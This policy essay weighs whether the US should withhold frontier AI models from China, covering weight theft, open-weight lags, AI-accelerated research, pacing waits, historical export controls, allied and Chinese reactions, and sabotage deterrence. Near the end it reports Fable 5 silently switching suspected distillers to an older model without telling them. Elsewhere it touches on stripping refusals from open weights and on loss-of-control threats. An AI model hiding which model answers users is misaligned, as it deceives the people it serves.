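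*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organisation RAND, is the usual standard for protecting models from theft. It identifies 38 ways to steal a model and defines five levels of security. A lab at the first level can stop amateurs, one at the third can stop criminal gangs and many insiders, and one at the fourth can stop most operations by the leading spy agencies. Only a lab at the fifth could stop an operation that such an agency treats as a top priority. RAND's researchers thought that reaching the fifth level would take years and need government help. The security standard Anthropic introduced in 2025 was not designed to stop the most capable states.

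Under broad denial, a Chinese agency would surely make stealing a model that could decide a war a top priority, so a lab that wanted to keep such a model for two years would need the fifth level. Selective withholding is less demanding. If defenders need three months to patch their software, the lab has to protect the weights only for that long, though a theft in the first week would still defeat the purpose.

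Thieves can do damage without taking a model's weights. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files to a personal account for about a year while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Knowledge of how to run a large training cluster helps with every later model, while a stolen model gradually falls behind newer ones. An employee can also remember much of this knowledge without copying any files.

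Model weights can leak when many people have them. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted a copy publicly online. Project Glasswing avoided this risk by giving partners API access instead of the weights, and Anthropic could withdraw SK Telecom's access immediately.

### Open weights and the limit they set

Publishing a model's weights amounts to a deliberate leak of this kind, and the developer can't reverse it. Users keep their copies and pass them on, so the old model stays in use even after the developer releases one with better safeguards. Users can also remove the old model's refusals, as a thief could, at far less cost than training a new model.

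American law does little to stop developers from releasing model weights openly. The export regulations exempt widely disseminated software, and the AI Diffusion Rule exempted open weights. The law is therefore strongest over weights that a company is already trying to keep secret. Washington could restrict open releases by American developers, but not by Chinese ones.

A government can withhold only those capabilities of its closed models that no open model has. Suppose an American model can carry out ten kinds of attack, and the best open models can carry out seven of them. Cutting off the American model denies a rival three. If Moonshot publishes a model next month that can carry out nine, the same restriction denies the rival only one but costs American companies just as much. Anthropic made this complaint in June, when Kimi K2.7 could do everything in the Amazon report.

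Chip controls still matter after a model is released, because serving millions of users or running a campaign with 100,000 agents at once takes a lot of hardware. Once a capability is public, a government can't keep a rival from having it but can still limit how much the rival uses it.

Chinese developers now supply many of the open models that people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that Chinese models made up about 17 per cent of downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. The OpenRouter figures suggest that their share of use has grown a lot since then, at least among developers who compare providers. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because a company may download a model a hundred times for testing or download it once and serve a million customers. Neither measure counts the copies people run privately,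 which a government would most want to know about.

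## How long a lead lasts and what it buys

Researchers usually measure the American lead with open-weight models, because anyone can test them and the best ones are Chinese. They take an open model's score on a set of tests and find when a closed model first did as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

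A gap measured this way grows by a day every day, then drops when somebody publishes a better open model, so an average is more informative than the gap on a single date. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch AI's general index and found an average gap of four months since January 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated three months.

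The gap seems wider in hacking. In October 2026, Barry reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two earlier Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. By late October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update, about six months after Mythos Preview had shown a similar skill.

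### Why the figures disagree

Developers can tune their models to well-known tests, which makes a follower look closer than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months when the questions are public, but 8 to 10 months when they are private. Distillation can have the same effect. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi says he thinks Moonshot partly distilled Kimi K3 from Claude and that the model does better on benchmarks than in practical work. He guessed the gap was about six months, whereas Raschka's method gave 95 days.

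Unreleased models distort the figures in the other direction. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up a large part of a several-month lead by doing so. Raschka counts from public release, so his method misses such delays. Chinese labs can hold models back too, and nobody outside the labs knows which side has more in reserve. Amodei, who has seen at least Anthropic's unreleased models, says American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

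These measures also describe past progress. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, points out that the gap at a given score differs from the distance to the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a three-month-old model, but the best closed model had reached 368 by December, and no one can yet say when an open model will reach that score. A government deciding what to withhold needs to know how long the rival will take to catch up from now, which depends on how fast each side is moving.

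### Whether automated research makes a lead last

Supporters of broad denial expect automated AI research to turn a short lead into a lasting one. The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks to study internal data and interview employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Counting every developer's models instead of only Anthropic's gave 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about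 80 per cent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's reasons for doubt. The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no serious obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

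Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Keeping this information secret is also a form of withholding, and it doesn't depend on export controls.

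In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the lab's internal index of ability rose at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the lab attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI may have started to help more during the autumn, but the October finding probably deserves more weight than an interview remark because it rests on measurements.

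Even strong feedback doesn't lengthen a lead by itself. Suppose the United States is three months ahead, and each country speeds up by the same amount when its models reach a given level. China then follows the same path three months later, so the lead doesn't change. But three months now brings more progress than before, so the difference in ability grows. thezvi made this point about Kimi K3 when he wrote that "the months are denser now".

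The lead grows only if the rival speeds up less than the leader does. The rows of the table show where the two would stand after a year if the leader improves at twice the old rate, as METR estimated for Anthropic, and the rival starts three months behind.

| Rival's pace, compared with the old rate | How long ago the leader was at the rival's level | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's current level |
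|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | They are level | None |
| 2 times | 3 months | 3 months |
| 1.5 times | 6 months | 8 months |
| No speed-up | 9 months | 18 months |

In the last row, the leader makes progress that would have taken 24 months at the old rate, and the rival makes 12 months' worth. With the original 6-month gap, the rival ends up 18 months behind at that rate. The leader covered that distance in 9 months, so Raschka's method would give a gap of 9 months, but the rival needs 18 months to cover it.

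Which row applies depends partly on compute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes the condition "given enough compute" in its account of how AI could come to design its own successors. When people do the research, a country short of chips can make up some of the difference with good engineers, and China has plenty. Automated researchers need chips both to run and to do experiments, so a country with a sixth of the compute could run perhaps a sixth as many of them. Chip controls therefore become more valuable as feedback gets stronger, because talent can offset less of the shortage.

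Copying helps the rival keep up. Besides distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, followers can buy what the leaders have already paid to develop. Models practise on simulated tasks called training environments. The newsletter Interconnects describes leading American labs paying huge sums for new ones, which the followers, often Chinese, buy later at a steep discount. Automated research could make distillation less useful, because a lab that keeps its best model for its own research gives competitors no answers to train on, though a thief could still take the model's weights.

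Some evidence suggests that open models are catching up. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports a Mozilla analysis of how long a task models can complete. It found that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, but that their task length was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 15 months. Such trends often break, and the analysis leaves out unreleased models.

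On general tests the gap has stayed at roughly three or four months since October 2025, although the estimates come from different indexes. Anthropic's pace apparently doubled over the same period. The gap may not have widened because Chinese labs sped up too, or because Anthropic's extra progress is mostly in models the public hasn't seen. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* supports the second explanation, since it finds that the acceleration is clear only when METR's data on internal models are included. If that is right, the true lead may already be growing, and the public figures would show it only later.

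### Spending a lead on caution

A lead could also give the leader time to be careful. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make models pursue the aims people intend. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes the passage. In November he proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

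If China doesn't wait, each US wait shortens the US lead by at most the length of the wait. A three-month lead is long enough for one wait of 60 or 90 days. A 12-month lead is long enough for six 60-day waits or four 90-day waits, and a 24-month lead for twice as many.

The number of waits the United States would need is a guess. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control. He uses this to mock Anthropic's self-imposed 14-day wait, since six of those total only 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would take 12 to 18 months, about as long as the lead Anthropic hopes to have by 2028.

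The real loss is probably smaller, because a lab can keep working with its older models during a wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, models the effect of applying a wait to every new model.

| Length of each wait | Six waits, if all progress stops | Lifland's median delay to fully automated AI research | Lifland's median delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
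|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | 360 to 540 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

On these estimates, a three-month lead would cover even the longer waits until models could do all AI research, but not the waits until they could do nearly all office work. The estimates are very uncertain, and such short waits would also give safety researchers little extra time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. No plausible lead over China is that long, so he wants Washington to pause research and seek an international agreement.

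Waiting also leaves a finished model on the developer's servers, where a rival could steal it and use it immediately, so security has to improve before waiting is safe. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, partly for this reason. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

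A leader may instead use its lead to go faster. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Competition among American labs also pushes them to go faster. They are usually only a few months apart, so a lab that waited 90 days alone could fall behind another American lab while China was still behind both. This helps explain why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself and asked Congress to impose the longer wait on everyone.

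Tech Trenches doubts even the delay in training, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Anthropic also released new models ten days after Amodei's September essay and ten days before its shares went on sale. METR measured the doubled pace while Amodei was calling for a slower one. Without a law that binds all the American labs, a national lead gives each of them very little room to wait.

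Anthropic used up part of a lead when it held Mythos back, and defenders seem to have benefited. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a summary of a paper that compared 13 large American companies in Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese technology companies, which had no access. The Glasswing companies disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than the comparison would predict. Compared with 26 large companies from outside China, the gain was only about 40 per cent. Anthropic chose the participants, and the flaws they found may not all have been fixed, but even a 40 per cent gain is substantial for a head start of a few months.

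### Earlier attempts to hold a lead

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. American officials had expected the monopoly to last longer. A few weeks before the test, the CIA's best guess was that the Soviets would have their first bomb in mid-1953.

Congress tried to protect the American nuclear monopoly with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime project, had already given Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. The Act did more to keep secrets from Britain, which had helped build the American bomb. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and Congress did not restore full cooperation on weapons until 1958.

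The monopoly also brought less influence than one might expect. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic energy under international control and give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it would have had to stop its own programme while the Americans still had theirs. China now makes much the same objection to an AI slowdown. The monopoly also didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

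This precedent suggests that theft can cut a lead short, and that a leader has to decide early what to do with one. An AI lead is harder to keep than a nuclear one, because a thief with a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, while a spy with a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium. But unlike a bomb, AI can help design its successors. If automated research has strong feedback, even a few months could matter more than they did in the 1940s.

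CoCom is a more encouraging precedent for broad denial. The United States and its allies used this committee to coordinate export controls against the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods, and any one of them could block an exception. The Soviet Union stayed years behind in computers for most of that time. In the early 1970s, its factories were starting to produce copies of IBM's System/360, which was announced in 1964. CoCom was only part of the reason for the lag, because Soviet industry was also bad at turning research into reliable products.

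CoCom leaked too. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, secretly sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, and a Norwegian company supplied the computer controls. Chipmaking tools today are similar, since a few allied companies make the best ones and a single determined seller can do a lot of damage. But the Soviet bloc bought little from the West and sold little that the West couldn't replace, whereas China is a major customer of the companies whose exports Washington wants to restrict and refines most of the world's rare earths. Its AI labs are also months behind instead of years. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus and includes Russia, so it can't easily play the same role.

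The encryption controls of the 1990s failed much faster. For years the United States generally let companies export encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke such a key by trying possibilities on about 120 computers for eight days. Supporters of PGP, a strong encryption program, printed its source code as a book, which was legal to export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

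Many websites and browsers still supported the weak export versions of encryption in 2015, long after the controls had ended. Researchers showed that year that an attacker could trick a modern connection into using one, so a policy meant to keep foreigners' messages readable had left Americans exposed too. Keeping the best security models from foreign defenders could have a similar effect, since American companies also run software that foreigners maintain.

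The history of encryption controls is a good guide to what happens when a government tries to restrict published algorithms or open weights. It is a weaker guide to closed frontier models, because anybody with a personal computer could run PGP, while training a frontier model takes a data centre that few organisations can afford.

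## What withholding costs: allies, retaliation, escalation and power at home

When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, companies and public bodies in allied countries lost access along with everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski note that these users got no warning and usually had no contractual remedy. A policy aimed at China can therefore harm people it doesn't target. It can also lead China to withhold things in return, make conflict more likely, and change who holds power inside the United States.

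### Allies who expect to lose access

The order came three days before G7 leaders met in Evian, France. Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that President Emmanuel Macron said there that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. French politicians from across the political spectrum reacted similarly. Mediafax's *„Războiul IA a început deja* reports that Jordan Bardella, on the far right, wanted more support for the French developer Mistral, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, refused to let France become a digital colony. The centrist Gabriel Attal called Anthropic America's Strait of Hormuz.

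Some Europeans were more sympathetic. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, praised American efforts to make AI companies release powerful models responsibly. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament quoted by Techstrong IT, accepted that Washington was right to take the security concerns seriously, but objected that Europe can't keep building on technology that a foreign government can switch off overnight.

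G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models. Unnamed sources told The National (2026) that sharing innovations this way would help keep China from catching up. Such a scheme would reduce the damage from withholding, but members would still depend on Washington to keep trusting them.

Asian competitors saw an opportunity in the export ban. Constantin (2026), in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*, reports that the Beijing company 360 Security launched a flaw-finding tool, Tulongfeng, which it said rivalled Mythos. In *Sakana Fugu*, the Japanese company Sakana AI promised frontier ability free of export controls, but Fugu is largely a coordinator of other companies' models. It splits a request into smaller tasks, hands them to several models, checks the results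 and combines them, according to The Indian Express' *What is Fugu, Sakana's new AI agent-orchestrator to help navigate export controls?* Fugu could switch to another model if Washington cut off one American model, but it would presumably get worse if Washington cut off all of them. Sakana told TechCrunch that American models remain important for Asia, according to Сизов (2026), in *Азійські стартапи штучного інтелекту запускають моделі, що подібні до Mythos*, a Ukrainian summary.

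A more ambitious response is "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can build, or at least run, without foreign permission. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a European Commission plan for home-grown AI tools and infrastructure, and a British project, backed by BAE Systems and other companies, to design a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Europe had started to reduce its dependence before June, partly because of American tariffs and President Trump's demands for Greenland. The European Parliament, for instance, had replaced Google with the French search engine Qwant, according to Fortune (2026).

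Money is the main limit on these plans. Mistral was reportedly seeking funds at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's, according to Semafor's *White House's Anthropic block set to dominate G7*. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of frontier training grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, if a frontier training run costs $1 billion today, one in three years would cost between $8 billion and $43 billion. They think most countries can realistically control how they run models and store data, but can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace. A "sovereign" system may often be a Chinese open-weight model running on American chips.

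Satellite navigation suggests that allies will pay for independence even when they have access. Until 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS), and even after that it could deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make Europe build Galileo, Russia revive GLONASS and China build BeiDou, for tens of billions of dollars in total. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites wouldn't be able to degrade the signal, but Europe kept building, and Galileo's first services began in 2016.

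GPS didn't lose its users, though, and most new phones combine its signals with Galileo's. Allies might likewise keep buying American AI while paying for a substitute they hope never to need. That substitute would be harder to maintain than Galileo, because a frontier model falls behind within months, while a navigation satellite works for a decade or more.

Supporters of withholding can fairly blame these reactions on a badly designed order, since a rule limited to Chinese companies would have upset allies much less. But good relations with allies also matter for denying China chips and tools, which depends on allied suppliers. Goujon and colleagues argue that the West can keep its advantage only by pooling allied demand and production to match China's scale. A Dutch government that expects to lose access to American models has less reason to give up its companies' sales to China.

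### Foreign researchers in American laboratories

Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, points out in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the June order barred some of the foreign employees who had built the two models. The Commerce Department exempted them two weeks later, but at first only for Mythos 5.

The United States was already attracting fewer AI researchers before the order. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford's AI Index, which found that the number moving there had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, including an 80 per cent drop in 2025 alone. The order gives a researcher choosing between California and Paris another reason to worry. Officials are right to be concerned that insiders will steal secrets, as the Google engineer convicted in January 2026 did. But vetting the people who handle model weights would address that concern with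 much less harm than barring people by nationality.

### Chinese retaliation

China's best means of retaliation is its dominance of rare-earth refining. Rare earths are metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and factory machinery. The timing of China's mineral controls suggests that it uses them partly to answer American controls on technology:

- In December 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These materials go into radar, night-vision equipment and ammunition.
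- In April 2025 China required licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, mainly in response to Trump's tariffs. A magnet shortage soon closed a Ford factory in Chicago for a week.
- In October 2025, ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies, China announced that even some foreign-made goods containing traces of its rare earths would need a Chinese licence.

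The October rules adopted the American method of regulating goods made abroad. In November each government suspended its new restrictions for a year. Washington had also lifted its controls on chip-design software in July to restore magnet shipments. The United States has therefore already lost some of its controls to retaliation, as well as factory production.

Supporters of withholding reply that giving in to such threats encourages more of them, and propose opening mines and refineries elsewhere instead. China also has a reason to use this power sparingly, because each cut-off makes alternative suppliers more profitable. But a refinery takes years to build. If the critical period for AI ends by 2030, as Dario Amodei expects, China will probably keep much of its leverage for most of that period.

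### What China withholds

China has begun to restrict its own AI exports. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. They are part of a wider revision of its export list that covers 40 technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry accepted comments until 15 November and required exporters to register certain transfers while it prepared the final rules.

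| Activity | Treatment in the Chinese draft |
|---|---|
| Deploying a model abroad that contains restricted technology | Controlled |
| Foreign customers using a model through an API, website or app | Exempt |
| Technology already public through open-source releases or papers | Exempt |
| New exports of open-source technology | Simplified licensing |
| Chinese companies running their own computing centres abroad | Simplified licensing |

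The draft does nearly the opposite of the American order of June, which cut off remote use. A Brazilian company could keep using an Alibaba model over the internet, but Alibaba might need a licence to install a restricted model on the Brazilian company's own servers. This would let Chinese developers keep selling abroad while the government supervises transfers of the underlying technology.

Open-weight models are the more important question for the rest of the world. AsiaOne adds that, as Reuters reported in July, Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Compliance Week argues that Beijing would need to add little to its 2023 release rules. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that such restrictions would expose countries that rely on Chinese open models in case Washington cuts off access to American ones. Those countries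 could keep the copies they had but would get no newer ones.

Not all of this is retaliation. The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, including by systems that write malicious software on their own, and a country with valuable technology has reasons to guard it whatever its rivals do. Moving abroad didn't free Manus, which makes AI agents, from Chinese control. Its Chinese founders had moved the company to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, reportedly for more than $2 billion, but the Chinese government blocked the sale in 2026.

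### Whether a bid for monopoly invites sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a rival that expects to fall permanently behind would sabotage the leader, a more drastic response than withholding minerals. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper.

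Their argument starts from the danger to the rival. Suppose one state tries to build superintelligence. If it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it might gain weapons that cancel the rival's nuclear deterrent. The rival has a strong reason to stop the project in either case, and several ways to do it:

1. Spies learn how the project works.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training data, the model or the chip factories.
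3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles destroy the data centre.
5. The rival threatens other targets, or starts a wider conflict.

Each state knows that others can do this, so none should dare to make an outright bid for monopoly. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. Burying a data centre wouldn't protect it, because it would take three to five times as long to build and saboteurs could strike before it was finished.

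Hendrycks and colleagues particularly oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. The site would be easy to spot by satellite, and many of the best researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. Broad denial is less provocative than such a project, since chip controls only slow a rival down. But Hendrycks and colleagues also write that superpowers won't accept a large disadvantage in AI, which is what broad denial aims to impose on China.

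Detection is the first difficulty for MAIM. Suppose a spy agency watches 20 large AI projects, one of which is a real bid for monopoly. It recognises a real bid 90 per cent of the time and wrongly suspects each harmless project 10 per cent of the time. On average it would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two in three alarms would be wrong. The real figures could easily be worse. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's permission, could give only a wide range for the speed-up there.

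States would also have to agree on what justifies an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research. A lab could get there gradually, by letting models do 26 per cent of the work, then 60, then 95. No single step is an obvious threshold for attack, and a state that waits for certainty may act too late. They recommend clearly communicated escalation ladders and more transparency about data centres. These measures would help, but rivals would still have to believe what they were told.

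Sabotage may not achieve much either. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a two-week power cut sets them back two weeks and a few hours of work. Destroying the chips would set them back months, but an attacker would need to find every important site and then do it again when the owner rebuilt. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model for covert sabotage, damaged roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran kept enriching uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that a delay is worth having, and that the fear of an attack might deter a project even if nobody attacked.

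The fear has to be credible, though, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a nuclear war. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and decided against it. Supporters of broad denial can therefore argue that China wouldn't risk its survival to prevent a 12-month American lead. They may be right about a lead of that size, but a lead that looked permanent would give China much more reason to take the risk.

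MAIM also conflicts with the security that withholding requires. Broad denial depends on labs keeping out China's best spies, but MAIM's threat of covert sabotage works only if those spies can get in. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences to keep both superpowers vulnerable.

### A separate case for denying terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues strongly support withholding AI from terrorists. They think attackers have the advantage in bioterrorism and in hacking infrastructure that is slow to patch. Threats of sabotage are meant to deter governments, which have data centres and cities to lose, but a small group planning to release a virus may have neither. China and the United States both benefit from keeping such groups weak, so this kind of withholding need not provoke either country.

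*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes tracking high-end chips, protecting model weights from theft, and making AI companies refuse dangerous requests, as DNA suppliers can refuse orders for known pathogens. Chip tracking seems the weakest of these against a small group. Sixteen H100s were enough for the Chinese military laboratory's request, and a terrorist group might manage with fewer. Protecting weights is more promising, as long as nobody publishes an open model with the same dangerous capabilities. Such protection also needn't undermine MAIM, because a lab can be secure enough to stop terrorists without being able to stop a leading spy agency.

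### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a war there would probably destroy or shut the factories. Some critics think denying China these chips removes a reason for it to keep the peace. To illustrate, the hypothetical figures below assume that America and its allies get 100 units of compute a year from Taiwan and 10 from elsewhere, while China makes 5 itself and could buy another 20 from Taiwan if Washington let it.

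| Situation | America and allies | China | America's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| China can buy Taiwanese chips | 110 | 25 | 4.4 times |
| China can't buy them | 110 | 5 | 22 times |
| War has closed the factories | 10 | 5 | 2 times |

China loses 20 units of compute in a war if it can buy the chips, but none if it can't. In the second case, the war also cuts America's advantage from 22 times to 2. The temptation to go to war would be strongest if Chinese leaders believed, as supporters of broad denial do, that AI was about to decide the balance of power.

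Supporters can answer that China would lose far more than chips if it invaded, including trade, soldiers and possibly the war itself, and that its claim to Taiwan is much older than AI. Weaker AI models might also make China's military less confident of winning. Even if China seized the factories intact, it would gain little, because they depend on foreign tools, parts and engineers. Chip policy would probably have only a small influence on China's decision. New factories in Arizona and elsewhere, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building, would reduce the temptation to invade, since America would lose less compute in a war.

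### Power at home

Whoever decides which capabilities to withhold gains power over citizens and competitors too. In an early example, Fable 5 passed questions that touched on hacking, biology or chemistry to an older model and told the user. When it flagged possible distillation, it switched models without telling the user. AI researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after release, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Anthropic had a reason for secrecy, because a copier who notices the switch can try to get around it, but customers briefly had no way to know which model was answering them.

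The Stimson Center accepts that temporarily restricting Mythos may have been right, but fears that repeated restrictions will leave a few companies and agencies in control of AI and draw money away from defence. The Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the cybersecurity agency CISA for 2027 while tightening access to models. Restricted access can also favour the companies involved. A bank in Project Glasswing could start searching its systems for vulnerabilities months before a smaller competitor, and RUSI expects early government access to help AI companies win public contracts.

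Many people saw the June order as favouritism or revenge. The Pentagon was already in dispute with Anthropic, and one of its senior officials had publicly called Amodei "a liar". The warning about Fable 5 then came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also competes with it. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project argues that even a sound technical complaint needs a fair process, and that nobody independent checked this one in public. He doesn't claim that the order was retaliation. Companies can show favouritism too. When Anthropic began writing a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, it included Amazon, Microsoft and Google but initially left out OpenAI (Fortune, 2026).

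Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would review frontier models for 30 days before release, mostly while developers were doing their own tests. In an emergency it could check a specific claim within 72 hours and impose a temporary order, but would have to publish written findings within 30 days. Courts could review its decisions, and orders would lapse if it missed its deadlines. It would match the remedy to the problem:

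| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak | Patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Narrower access and more detailed logs |
| High-risk skill with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions until the developer fixes them |
| Acute threat to national security | Emergency order and classified review |

Fable 5 would have needed only a patch if Anthropic's account of the Amazon technique was right, but a stronger response would have been justified if the government's was. The agency's main job would have been to find out which account was right.

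The agency would need far more resources than CAISI, the government's current testing centre, which has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024, according to Rasser. Industry might still capture the agency, so he proposes fixed terms for its leaders, public funding and several competing outside evaluators. RUSI wants common standards for who gets access. It contrasts the secret American threshold for reviewing models with the European Union's AI Act, which sets out the regulator's powers in published law.

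Supporters of withholding could reply that AI is already concentrated, because few companies can afford to train frontier models, and that releasing a dangerous one would give power to criminals as well as citizens. That is a good argument against immediate release, but it doesn't cover what a government might do with a capability that only it and one company hold. Officials could use their early access under the June executive order to fix flaws in hospitals' software, or to collect flaws for spying, including on Americans. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose the flaws its agencies find, but that procedure is executive policy, which a president can change without Congress.
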